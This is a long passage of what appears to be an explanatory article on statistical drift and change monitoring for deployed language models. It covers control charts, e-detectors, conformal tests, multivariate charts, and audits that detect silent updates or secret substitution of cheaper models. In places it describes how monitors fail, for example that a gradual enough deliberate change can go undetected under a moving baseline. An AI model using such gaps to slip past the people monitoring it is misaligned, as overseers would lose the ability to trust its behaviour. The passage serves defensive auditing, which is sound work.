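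Gandy and Lau apply the procedure to CUSUM charts, where the p-value is the probability that a chart would be at least that high at that time if nothing had changed. They had in mind monitoring hospitals, which keep operating after an alarm, so their charts also continue after a signal. A ceiling on the chart's value lets it come down soon after a hospital recovers. In 10,000 simulations of 100 streams over 100 time points, the false discovery rate stayed below the 5% limit they had set. The guarantee assumes that each stream's normal behaviour is known exactly and that the streams are independent, which they are not when users all read the same news.

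It also holds only at times fixed in advance. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that it does not cover an operator who waits for the first alarm and then acts on it. If no user's assistant ever changes and ARL0 is finite, a first alarm eventually comes, and every alarm raised at that moment is false, so the false discovery rate there is 100% however long the wait. They propose limiting the ratio of the false discovery rate to the expected length of monitoring. An operator who accepts a false discovery rate of 10% over an expected 100 days would cap this ratio at 0.001 per day, which also guarantees an ARL0 of at least 1,000 days.

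Combining the evidence from all users is a more efficient way to learn whether a provider has altered the model at all, as opposed to which users have changed. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) treats the search for one change common to many streams as a separate problem from the search for changes in each. Suppose an update shifts reply length for all 10,000 users by a tenth of each user's own standard deviation. Alarms from the individual charts rise only from 27 a day to 28. But if the operator measures each reading's deviation from that user's baseline, in units of that user's standard deviation, and averages the 10,000 results, the average has a standard deviation of 0.01 when users vary independently. The update moves this average by ten of its standard deviations, and a Shewhart chart signals the same day.

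## Limits that are estimated, moving or distribution-free

The examples so far assumed that the operator knows the true baseline mean, that readings are mostly independent, and that normal behaviour doesn't change. Few operators can rely on these assumptions. Each can fail even if all users are alike, and each failure changes ARL0. Newer tests based on betting avoid some of these assumptions but detect changes more slowly.

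### Baselines estimated from limited data

Suppose the baseline period happened to contain few refusals, so the operator's estimate of the mean is too low. Later readings then average slightly above it, and a CUSUM chart adds up the differences until it raises a false alarm. If the estimate is too high, the chart rarely raises false alarms but is slow to detect a real rise. ARL0 is therefore a random quantity that depends on which baseline data the operator happened to collect.

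*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) studies a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and a threshold of 2.84, which has an ARL0 of 100 when the operator knows the mean. An error in the baseline mean has the same effect on false alarms as adding that error to k, so Siegmund's approximation gives the resulting ARL0.

| Baseline readings | ARL0 if the baseline mean is one standard error too low | ARL0 if it is one standard error too high |
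|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54 | 200 |
| 200 | 73 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 116 |

About one baseline in three is off by at least this much. Gandy and Kvaløy find that when the operator also has to estimate the standard deviation from 50 readings, more than one chart in five has an ARL0 below 50.

Choosing the threshold so that ARL0 is right on average over all the baselines the operator might have drawn makes the false alarm problem worse. A few lucky baselines produce very large values of ARL0, which pull up the average, so the operator lowers the threshold to bring the average back to 100. Unlucky baselines then give even more false alarms. Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior*, points out an absurd result in earlier work that tuned charts this way. The charts took 13.1 samples on average to detect a 20% rise in the standard deviation when the baseline had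 only ten samples, but 22.6 when the baseline was perfectly known. Detection was faster with the ten-sample baseline only because the tuning had tightened the limits.

Gandy and Kvaløy instead guarantee a minimum ARL0 with a stated probability, such as 90%. Their method is a bootstrap, which uses resampled data to learn how far an estimate is likely to be off:

1. Estimate the mean and standard deviation from the baseline.
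2. Treat these estimates as the truth, generate many artificial baselines of the same size, and estimate the mean and standard deviation again from each.
3. For each artificial baseline, compare the threshold the operator would have chosen with the one that would really have given an ARL0 of 100.
4. Raise the real threshold by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of the artificial baselines.

For a baseline of 50 readings in which only the mean is unknown, Siegmund's approximation gives an adjusted threshold of about 3.85 instead of 2.84. The average delay for a shift of one standard deviation rises from six readings to eight. If the readings are far from normal, as reply lengths may be, the operator can build the artificial baselines by resampling the actual readings. In Gandy and Kvaløy's tests on skewed data, the version based on a normal distribution missed its target, while the resampling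 version did well, particularly with 500 readings.

Gandy and Kvaløy call the added delay slight for the fairly large shift they tested, but Knoth's results suggest that it is much longer for small changes. Knoth charts the variance of the readings, which is worth watching in a language model because an update can make answers more erratic without altering their average. The chart is an EWMA with λ = 0.1, and each point is the variance of a sample of five. Knoth sets the limits so that the probability of a false alarm within the first 1,000 points is 25%, allowing for random variation in both the baseline and the monitoring. With a baseline of 50 samples, the upper limit has to rise by only 4.5%, yet the average time to detect a 20% rise in the standard deviation goes from 38 samples to 85. A 50% rise takes 9.5 samples instead of 8.1. Knoth's rough rule is to widen the limits by 10% for a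 baseline of 20 samples, 5% for 50, 3% for 100 and 1% for 400.

These effects matter most for charts of individual users. For example, a one-sided CUSUM of reply length with k = 0.5 and h = 5, taking one reading per conversation, should have an ARL0 of about 930 conversations. But if a customer's baseline mean is estimated from 36 past conversations, its standard error is a sixth of a standard deviation. One such customer in six has a baseline at least that much too low, and an ARL0 of about 250 or less. Another one in six has an ARL0 above 4,000. To guarantee an ARL0 of at least 930 for nine customers in ten, the operator would have to raise h to about 7.7, and a shift of one standard deviation would then take 16 conversations to detect instead of 10. These figures don't allow for error in the estimated standard deviation.

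Limits are harder still to estimate for refusals. Even if every customer had a 5% refusal rate, about one in six would have no refusals in 36 conversations. Their estimated standard deviation would be zero, so their first refusal would set off an alarm.

### Correlated readings

The simplest model of correlation between successive days is a first-order autoregression,

xₜ − μ = φ(xₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ,

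in which each day keeps a fraction φ of the previous day's deviation and adds a fresh, independent shock εₜ.

A Shewhart chart copes well with φ = 0.5 if its limits use the true standard deviation of the daily readings. Days outside the limits come in clusters, so ARL0 even rises a little, to about 390. Charts with a memory do badly. They rely on the errors of neighbouring days cancelling out, and correlated errors cancel less. On an EWMA chart, the correlation multiplies the variance of the smoothed value by

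[1 + φ(1 − λ)] / [1 − φ(1 − λ)].

With λ = 0.2 and φ = 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of 1.4/0.6, or 2.33, and the standard deviation by a factor of 1.53. Limits the operator meant to set at three standard deviations are actually at 1.96. On the refusal chart, the smoothed rate would be outside its limits of 4.3% and 5.7% on one day in twenty, and ARL0 would fall from about 560 days to roughly 70.

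An operator can respond by charting residuals, averaging readings in batches or widening the limits. The table shows how some of these choices perform when φ = 0.5 and the mean rises by one standard deviation of the daily readings. The figures are calculated from the autoregressive model, with φ treated as known.

| Chart | ARL0 (days) | Average days to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart of daily readings | 390 | 55 |
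| Shewhart chart of residuals | 370 | 124 |
| Shewhart chart of weekly averages | 370 | 28 |
| CUSUM of residuals | 465 | 23 |
| CUSUM of independent readings, for comparison | 465 | 10 |

Residuals, the errors in predicting each reading from the day before, are independent, so the textbook ARL0 applies again. But once the mean has risen, yesterday's reading is high too, and the prediction rises by half as much as the mean. From the second day on, the residuals shift by only 0.58 of their own standard deviation. A Shewhart chart of residuals is therefore much worse at detecting the rise than a Shewhart chart of the raw readings. A CUSUM suits residuals better because it adds up small shifts over many days.

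Weekly averages are nearly independent of one another, with a correlation of about 0.12, and they remove any difference between weekdays and weekends, but even a disastrous change on a Monday goes unnoticed until the week is over. The EWMA chart above would need limits 1.53 times as wide for the intended share of days to fall outside them. A CUSUM of the raw readings with a higher threshold would do about as well as the CUSUM of residuals, but the operator would have to find that threshold by simulation.

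No remedy brings the figure back to ten days, because over a long series with φ = 0.5, three readings carry about as much information about the mean as one independent reading.

### Baselines that move

Deviations that last for months are hard to call noise, and the operator may prefer to say that normal behaviour has changed. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulates a case in which it should change. Five AI agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, answer 50 questions from their own stored notes. The right answers to ten of the questions change from time to time, and the agents can keep up only by questioning one another and saving the replies. Learning was desirable here, because agents that never replaced a saved answer ended up with about 20% accuracy on those ten questions.

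Helm and colleagues reduced the state of a group of agents at each step to a single number, based on how similar the agents' answers were, and plotted it on a Shewhart chart. With limits fixed using steps 100 to 300, the number later drifted below the lower limit and triggered repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. With limits recomputed at every step from the previous 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within them.

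They prove as a lemma that a moving baseline limits how long a lasting shift can be detected. Suppose the readings shift at some step and stay shifted. After 200 more steps, the window contains only shifted readings, and the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. The same happens to a CUSUM with a moving-window baseline, except that any evidence that accumulated while the shift was entering the window remains. They also prove that a deliberate change can go undetected with a moving baseline if it is gradual enough.

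The lemma assumes that readings are independent and follow one distribution until the shift. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this does not hold in their own simulation, but they expect similar results under weaker conditions. They also computed each step's number using data from later steps, so their charts were not live.

Suppose a Shewhart chart receives one independent reading a day, and the readings undergo a lasting rise of one standard deviation. With a fixed baseline, the chart is certain to raise an alarm eventually, and takes 44 days on average. With a 200-day moving baseline, it has about a 60% chance of raising an alarm before the window has absorbed the rise.

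For silent drift this is a serious defect, because the absorbed change may be the one the operator wanted to detect. An operator who wants to know whether a model still behaves as it did when tested in January needs a baseline from January. With a fixed probe set, there is seldom a reason to replace the original baseline unless the right answers change. On live traffic, a moving baseline can help catch sudden changes, but it would be wise to compare current behaviour with the original baseline periodically as well.

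### Tests that work by betting

A significance test at the 5% level assumes that the operator looks at the data once. An operator who repeats the test every day as data accumulate will eventually get a false alarm. Some newer tests remain valid however often the operator looks, and they are easiest to understand as bets.

Imagine a gambler who starts with a fortune of 1 and bets against the claim that the model refuses at most 5% of conversations. After each conversation, multiply the fortune by

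L = 1 + 2(x − 0.05),

where x is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal multiplies the fortune by 2.9 and any other reply multiplies it by 0.9. If the refusal rate is 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. Four conversations of which the first and last are refusals take the fortune to 2.9, 2.61, 2.35 and 6.81.

A theorem published by Jean Ville in 1939 shows that if such a gambler makes only fair or unfavourable bets, the probability that the fortune ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the betting continues. An operator who raises an alarm when the fortune reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Statisticians call the fortune an e-process, which is defined by the property that, if nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the gambler decides to stop.

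This simple version is poor at detecting late changes. While the refusal rate is 5%, the fortune typically shrinks by nearly 5% per conversation. If the rate jumps to 14.5% after 1,000 such conversations, the gambler needs about 730 more just to bring the fortune back to 1.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by sending in a new gambler with a fortune of 1 at every reading and adding up all the fortunes:

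Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0.

The same four conversations now give totals of 2.9, 3.51, 4.06 and 14.7. If the operator raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/α, ARL0 is at least 1/α. The same guarantee holds if the operator tracks only the richest gambler's wealth, Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1), instead of the total.

The logarithm of that second version is a CUSUM. For normal readings and k = 0.5, the threshold h = 5 corresponds to a fortune of e⁵, or 148, so Shin and colleagues' theorem guarantees an ARL0 of at least 148, although the true value is 931. For the theorem to guarantee 931, an operator would have to raise h to 6.8, and detecting a shift of one standard deviation would then take about 14 readings instead of 10.

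In return, the operator doesn't have to describe normal behaviour exactly. Normal can be a range, and readings may follow different distributions as long as all of those distributions lie within it. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that was losing heavily in 2010–11. They defined normal as an average margin of −1 point or worse, assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points, and set ARL0 to at least 1,000 games. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. Similarly, an operator unsure whether the baseline refusal rate is 4.8% or 5.3% could define normal as anything up to 6%, but would then detect small rises above 5% late or never.

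A chart with an ARL0 guarantee can still be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. A limit on the probability of ever raising one is stricter, but Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that under such a limit the detection delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time before the change, even for an operator who knows both distributions exactly. For a chart that will run for years and whose operator can investigate an occasional false alarm, the ARL0 guarantee seems the better choice.

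Both guarantees require every bet to be fair or worse, given everything that came before. For the refusal bet, each conversation must have at most a 5% chance of refusal, whatever happened in the previous ones. Users who retry refused requests break this condition. One remedy is to include this dependence in the definition of normal behaviour. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) offers both kinds of guarantee and includes a detector for yes-or-no readings in which the chance of a yes depends on the previous reading.

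### When the normal distribution of scores is unknown

For a score such as reply length, the operator may not know the distribution well enough to set fair odds. Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by using bets on ranks. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form, which compares each new score with a set of reference scores and computes p, the share of scores that are at least as large as the new one, counting the new score itself and breaking ties at random. If a reply is longer than all but four of 99 reference replies, p is between 0.04 and 0.05. A gambler who expects longer replies bets on small values of p and multiplies the fortune by 1 − (p − 0.5), about 1.45 here.

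The bet is fair if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Then p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of reply lengths, and Ville's limit on false alarms applies.

In the standard form, each new score joins the reference set. After a change, the changed scores fill up the set and later ones look ordinary again, much as a moving baseline absorbs a shift. Keeping the reference set fixed avoids this, but then every bet relies on the same sample, which may be unrepresentative, and the usual proof of a limit on false alarms no longer works. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies such a test to the classifiers that screen AI systems' inputs and outputs. For this reason it claims no proven limit, though it reports low false-alarm rates in its trials.

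Liu and colleagues restore the guarantee by deducting enough from every bet to cover the likely error in the reference set. For the customer with 36 past conversations, with a 5% allowance for an unrepresentative baseline and normally distributed scores, the bets lose money on average unless the customer's replies have shifted by more than about 0.85 standard deviations. With 1,000 reference conversations, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations is enough. Their method also detected changes that came after 4,000 to 8,000 readings without a change two to five times as fast as earlier conformal tests.

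Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the tax by working out the exact odds. If n reference scores divide the line into n + 1 gaps, and t − 1 new scores have arrived, of which Nⱼ fell into gap j, then the next one falls there with probability

(1 + Nⱼ) / (n + t).

A gap that already contains many scores is probably wide, so another score there is less surprising. This keeps the bets fair, but it also means that repeated evidence of a real change counts for less each time. When the change is present from the start and n is 36, the expected payoff per unit staked has fallen to about half by the 38th new conversation. Kuang and Xia prove that some such ceiling applies to every test that makes no assumption about the distribution, so more monitoring cannot make up for a short baseline.

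### Betting when the users change

A change in the mix of users breaks exchangeability. When the often-refused group grows from 10% to 25% of traffic, refusals become more common later in the sequence, so the possible orders are no longer equally likely. If a gambler bets on a rise from 5% to 6.5%, the fortune would grow about ninefold per 1,000 conversations and typically pass 1,000 on the fourth day. The mathematics still holds, because the data have changed even though the model has not. Correlation over time also breaks exchangeability. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), a paper on forecasting models that keep adapting after release, warns that the scores used to monitor them can inherit correlation from the forecast errors.

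Prinster and colleagues respond by weighting each reference score by how much more or less common its kind of input has become. In the refusal example, a baseline conversation from the growing group would count 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 times, and any other would count 0.75/0.90 = 0.83 times. This reverses the reweighting in the previous section, because it adjusts the baseline to the new mix and leaves the new traffic unchanged.

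One test of the weighted martingale used a model that makes predictions from a US survey of medical spending. After the 500th of 3,000 cases, the researchers changed the mix of people. The model's prediction intervals still contained the truth at least 90% of the time, as intended, so no alarm was needed. The ordinary martingale raised one anyway, but the weighted one did not. When the researchers instead changed the relation between inputs and outcomes, both martingales took about 115 cases on average to raise an alarm. These tests used small neural networks on tables and images, so the result may not carry over to conversations, whose inputs are much harder to compare.

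The guarantee for the weighted test holds if the response to any given input has not changed and the weights are exactly right. An alarm means that at least one of these conditions is false. In practice, a classifier learns the weights during monitoring, and its mistakes can look like drift. Early versions of the paper misstated the theorem. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations and added a condition on how observations may depend on earlier ones. Their application satisfies this condition.

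As a partial check, *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares the weighted baseline scores with a small sample of scores from the new population. A mismatch shows that the weights are wrong or the responses have changed, but not which. Either problem can also be present without a mismatch, since some changes don't alter the distribution of scores. An operator who doubts the weights would still have to look at the conversations or send the model fixed prompts.

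### Betting on fixed prompts

Monitoring with fixed prompts doesn't depend on what users send, so it needs no weights to adjust for differences between users. *SLICE* (Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron, 2026) uses fixed prompts to audit a provider that may secretly send a fraction θ of requests to a cheaper model. The advertised model was Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 8B, and the substitute was the smaller Qwen3 1.7B. One prompt asks for eight random digits. The larger model answered 73951842 in 29% of 28,000 trials, while the smaller one answered 0123456789, which has ten digits instead of eight, in 95%.

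The auditor tests every candidate value of θ at once. For each new reply Y, the auditor generates K reference replies Ỹ₁, …, Ỹ_K from trusted copies of the two models, mixed in the proportion that the candidate implies. A scoring function T, fixed before the reply arrives, rates how strongly a reply speaks against the candidate. The fortune that bets against the candidate is then multiplied by

(K + 1) T(Y) / [T(Y) + T(Ỹ₁) + … + T(Ỹ_K)].

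If the candidate is correct, the real reply is one more draw from the same mixture, so the average factor is 1 however crude the scoring function is. The auditor rules out a candidate when the fortune against it reaches 10, so the chance of ever ruling out the true value is at most 10%. A poor scoring function slows detection but does not push false alarms above that limit.

Cortinovis and colleagues ran this on real replies with simulated routing, 200 times for each setting, with K = 10. When the substitute answered 10% of requests, the test ruled out honest service after a median of 16 replies. A simpler betting test, which used only whether each reply looked atypical, needed 73. The true fraction was wrongly ruled out in at most 8% of runs on this prompt. A conventional 90% confidence interval, recomputed after every reply, excluded the true value at some point in up to 70% of runs.

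The audit requires running copies of both models with the provider's settings, which rules out most commercial models. It also assumes that θ is constant, so it estimates the amount of substitution but not when it began.

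## Watching several measures at once

Every chart so far has tracked a single score, but an update can change a model's refusals, answer length, tone and accuracy, together or separately. An operator could keep a separate chart for each measure. If five independent measures each have a Shewhart chart with limits at three standard deviations, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.0027)⁵, or 1.3%. A false alarm then occurs about every 75 days, instead of every 370 with a single chart.

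Widening all the limits to 3.46 standard deviations restores the average of 370 days between false alarms, but it slows detection. When a measure shifts by one standard deviation, its chart takes 144 days on average to signal, instead of 44.

Behaviour scores are also rarely independent. Refusals tend to be short, for example, so a day with many refusals tends to have a low average response length. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* warns that separate charts can miss real changes in correlated measures, because a pair of readings can be very unusual even when each is ordinary by itself. Wider limits make these changes even easier to miss.

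### Hotelling's T-squared

Hotelling's T-squared measures how far a whole set of readings lies from its baseline, allowing for the correlations. Put the day's readings in a vector x and their baseline means in a vector μ. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each reading and the covariance of each pair. Then

T² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

With two measures, written as deviations z₁ and z₂ in standard deviations, and a correlation ρ between them, this becomes

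T² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

If the measures are uncorrelated, T² is the sum of the squared deviations. If they usually move in opposite directions, T² is large when they move together. The chart has only an upper limit, which comes from the chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are measures. For an ARL0 of 370, this limit is 11.8 for two measures and 18.2 for five.

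A customer-service assistant might have 1,000 independent conversations a day and refuse 5% of them in 50 words each. If its other answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 50, the daily average length averages 287.5 words, with a standard deviation of 2.3, and its correlation with the refusal rate is about −0.75.

One day there are 60 refusals and the average length is 291 words. Both readings are about 1.5 standard deviations above their means, so neither chart signals. But T² is 17.3, which an unchanged assistant would exceed about once in 5,600 days. Sixty refusals should have pulled the average length down to 285 words. For it to reach 291, the other answers must have averaged 306 words instead of 300. An average of 284 words that day would have been as far below the mean as 291 is above it, but T² would have been only 2.5.

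T-squared is most useful when nobody has thought of the right measure to chart. In this case, an ordinary Shewhart chart of the length of non-refused answers would have shown the same change, at 3.9 standard deviations.

### Multivariate charts with a memory

The T-squared chart uses only the current day's readings, so like the Shewhart chart it is slow to detect small changes. The multivariate EWMA chart smooths the vector of readings, with weight λ on the newest, just as an ordinary EWMA smooths a single measure. It then computes T² for the smoothed vector, whose covariance matrix approaches Σ × λ/(2 − λ) over time. Successive T² values are correlated, so the chi-squared limit no longer gives the intended ARL0. Operators take the limit from tables or simulation instead.

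There are several multivariate CUSUMs. The one in TIBCO's *Multivariate Quality Control Computational Details*, a software manual, is due to Pignatiello and Runger. It adds up the deviation vectors since the last reset, giving a total Cₜ after nₜ readings, and plots

max(0, √(Cₜᵀ Σ⁻¹ Cₜ) − k nₜ), with k = 0.5.

The sum restarts when the plotted value is zero. Deviations in random directions mostly cancel out, but a lasting shift keeps moving the total in the same direction.

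Lowry, Woodall and colleagues introduced the multivariate EWMA in *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart* (1992) and found that it detects shifts about as fast as multivariate CUSUMs. The speed of all these charts depends on the shift δ only through its noncentrality parameter, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, which is the squared size of the shift after allowing for correlation. If the assistant's other answers grow by 1.6 words, the length chart shifts by only 0.67 standard deviations, but the square root of the noncentrality parameter is 1. Lowry and colleagues also advise running a T-squared chart alongside, because the smoothed vector may have drifted one way when a change pushes it the other way, and the change first has to cancel that drift.

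### Adding measures that don't change

Each extra measure adds noise to T² and raises its control limit, which slows detection if the drift doesn't affect that measure. The table assumes uncorrelated, normally distributed measures with a known baseline, and an update that shifts one of them by two standard deviations.

| Measures on the chart | Limit for T² | Average days to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
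| 1 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 18.2 | 18 |
| 10 | 26.9 | 31 |
| 20 | 42.1 | 55 |

Five separate charts with limits at 3.46 standard deviations would catch the same change in 13 or 14 days, sooner than T-squared. T-squared is faster when a change is spread across the measures. If all five shift by 0.9 standard deviations, it takes about 18 days, while the separate charts take about 39. The choice therefore depends on whether drift is confined to a few measures, and even in other fields, such as the charting of people's moods, the way to settle it is to try both.

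Shin and colleagues offer another way to combine measures, without a covariance matrix. They prove that the average of several e-detectors, the betting totals described earlier, is itself an e-detector with the same guaranteed ARL0. An operator can therefore run one for each measure and raise an alarm when the average reaches the usual threshold. This works even if the measures are correlated, provided that every bet is fair given the past readings of all the measures. If only one measure out of five changes, its total has to climb about five times as high to raise an alarm. For a shift of one standard deviation in normally distributed readings, with bets tuned to that shift, the alarm comes roughly three readings later.

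### Estimating the covariance matrix

For five measures, the operator has to estimate five means, five variances and ten covariances, a total of 20 quantities. For twenty measures, the total is 230. If the baseline is 30 days long and the operator uses the limits in the table as though the estimates were exact, about one reading in 35 is a false alarm with five measures, and about one in eight with ten.

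*Multivariate Control Charts* gives a corrected limit for p measures and m baseline readings, when each point is a single reading:

limit = [p(m + 1)(m − 1) / (m(m − p))] × F,

in which F is the matching upper percentage point of the F distribution with p and m − p degrees of freedom. For five measures, the limit rises from 18.2 to about 30 with a 30-day baseline, and to about 21 with 100 days. This makes the false-alarm rate right only on average over possible baselines.

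Rare yes-or-no behaviours can cause frequent false alarms even when the operator knows the baseline exactly. Suppose one of the five measures counts a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 5,000, such as the model threatening a user. With 1,000 conversations a day, the expected daily count is 0.2. Two cases in a day are four standard deviations above that mean and contribute 16.2 to T². The alarm limit is 18.2, so ordinary variation in the other four measures is usually enough to exceed it. Days with two cases are not very rare, so ARL0 falls from 370 days to about 67. An operator would do better to chart such behaviours separately with exact limits, or to count them monthly. For scores that are merely skewed, like length, simulating the limit from baseline data is usually enough.

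### Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm on a T-squared chart doesn't identify the measure responsible. The operator can split T² into a part for each measure, but the size of each part depends on the order in which the measures are considered. On the day with 60 refusals, T² was 17.3. If the refusal rate is considered first, it accounts for 2.1, and length, given that many refusals, accounts for the other 15.2. If length is considered first, it accounts for 2.3, and refusals, given that length, account for 15.0. The split therefore doesn't show whether the answers were too long for the number of refusals or the refusals too many for the length of the answers. With five measures, there are 120 possible orders. The individual charts may narrow the search, but somebody will probably have to read the conversations.

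### User mix in the covariance matrix

Differences between users can be correlated across measures. The earlier formula for the variance of a daily average still holds, but the between-user variance B and the within-user variance W become matrices. More conversations per user give B more weight, which can change the correlations as well as the variances. For the customer-service assistant, let the intraclass correlation be 0.05 for refusals and 0.10 for length, and suppose that users who often get refusals also tend to get long answers, with a correlation of 0.5 between their long-run averages. With one conversation per user, the correlation between the daily refusal rate and the daily average length is −0.75, as before. With 20 conversations per user, it is about −0.03. A covariance matrix estimated when users had few conversations each would be badly wrong for users who have many.

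A shift in the mix of users can also look like a joint change in the model's behaviour. Suppose the often-refused group, whose growth from 10% to 25% of traffic raised the refusal rate to 6.5%, also asks more complicated questions, so that its non-refusal answers average 340 words while everyone else's average 296. The same growth then raises the overall average length of non-refusal answers to 306 words. This is nearly the same pattern as on the day with 60 refusals, although the assistant treats every user as before. Because the T-squared chart is more sensitive to joint changes, it gives a false alarm about four days in five, compared with about one day in four for the refusal chart.

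If the mix of users already fluctuated during the baseline period, Σ includes those fluctuations and T² gives less weight to changes in that direction. That prevents many false alarms, but it also hides any model update that has the same effect on refusals and length. Reweighting every measure to the baseline mix before computing T² avoids this trade-off for the user groups that the operator records.

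### Comparing whole distributions of answers

An operator who cannot decide what to measure can compare the texts themselves, for example by turning each text into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that sorts baseline embeddings into clusters and then tracks the share of new texts in each. Adding clusters made the system more sensitive, up to somewhere between six and ten clusters. The researchers simulated drift by changing the mix of topics in newsgroup posts and the mix of groups mentioned in online comments. Such a method would be sensitive to a change in users by design, so on live traffic it cannot show that the model has changed.

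Fixed prompts remove that problem. Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, sends a service 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts every few hours and embeds the answers. For each prompt it computes the energy distance between the baseline answers X and the new answers Y,

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

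where X′ and Y′ are further independent draws. This is twice the average distance between the two sets, minus the average distance within each. It is zero if the distributions match. The system adds up the distances over all prompts, then repeatedly shuffles the old and new answers together to see how often chance alone would produce a total that large. In tests on models that the researchers altered themselves, it caught a new model family, a version upgrade, a change of serving software and a reduction in precision at the next hourly reading. Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 readings to detect.

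### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the texts directly, without embeddings. Their test estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which relies on a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two answers are. If Y and Y′ are answers from the reference model and Z and Z′ are answers from the service under test, then

MMD = E k(Y, Y′) + E k(Z, Z′) − 2E k(Y, Z).

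The simplest kernel is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to audit which tools an AI agent picks, where the MMD is the squared distance between two sets of tool frequencies. If an agent used to choose web search 70% of the time and a calculator 30%, and the split is now 60% to 40%, the MMD is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. This kernel doesn't help with long answers, because every answer in the two samples may be different. Gao and colleagues therefore use a kernel, related to the Hamming distance, that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word).

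The main simulations used 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages as prompts, and the models continued each for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt from each side of the comparison and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration, such as lower precision or a watermark, about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It could detect further training on computer code even though the prompts had nothing to do with code, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on a fixed probe set.

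They then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and no single test cost more than a dollar. A service passed if its answers matched those from either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. Eleven services failed. The answers from one of them, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B, differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

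### Tests on features of the text

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, return to simple scores, such as word count, sentiment and vocabulary variety, but compare the whole distribution of each. They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They had language models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They then mixed the output of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with that of its replacement to see how small a difference in the mixture the test could detect.

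With 11,000 texts in each collection, word count alone distinguished 97% of pairs that differed by three percentage points in their share of the newer model. A combined test of all the features, which used a stricter threshold for each to limit false alarms, caught none of these pairs and needed a difference of four points. Irrelevant measures again made the test less sensitive, although nobody could have known beforehand that word count would do best. A reading of this size is also expensive to repeat every day.

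### Cheaper successors

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper method, B3IT. It uses prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two first tokens. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so the model starts giving the same token every time. B3IT sends five such prompts three times each and reads only the first token. On small models with known alterations, it reached an AUC of 0.9, meaning that a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one 90% of the time. Hourly monitoring would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $67 for a version of Gao and colleagues' test, which reached an AUC of 0.88.

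Other successors compare a service with a trusted copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) needs only one answer per prompt from the service and checks how probable that answer is under the claimed model. This check requires the model's weights, so it won't work for most commercial models. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that telling two models apart is a different problem from checking whether one service has changed since last month. Gao and colleagues' test can do either, because its reference answers may come from the same service at an earlier date.

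### From one comparison to a chart

None of these results includes an ARL0. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated daily on fresh data, gives a false alarm about every 20 days, and an hourly test gives more than one a day. An AUC is even less informative because it averages over all thresholds, while a chart uses one very strict threshold. With B3IT, an unchanged model whose top two tokens are exactly tied gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. If an alarm requires all five prompts to do this, the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,024 readings, or about once in six weeks of hourly monitoring. But a change that breaks only four of the five ties will then often go undetected for several readings.

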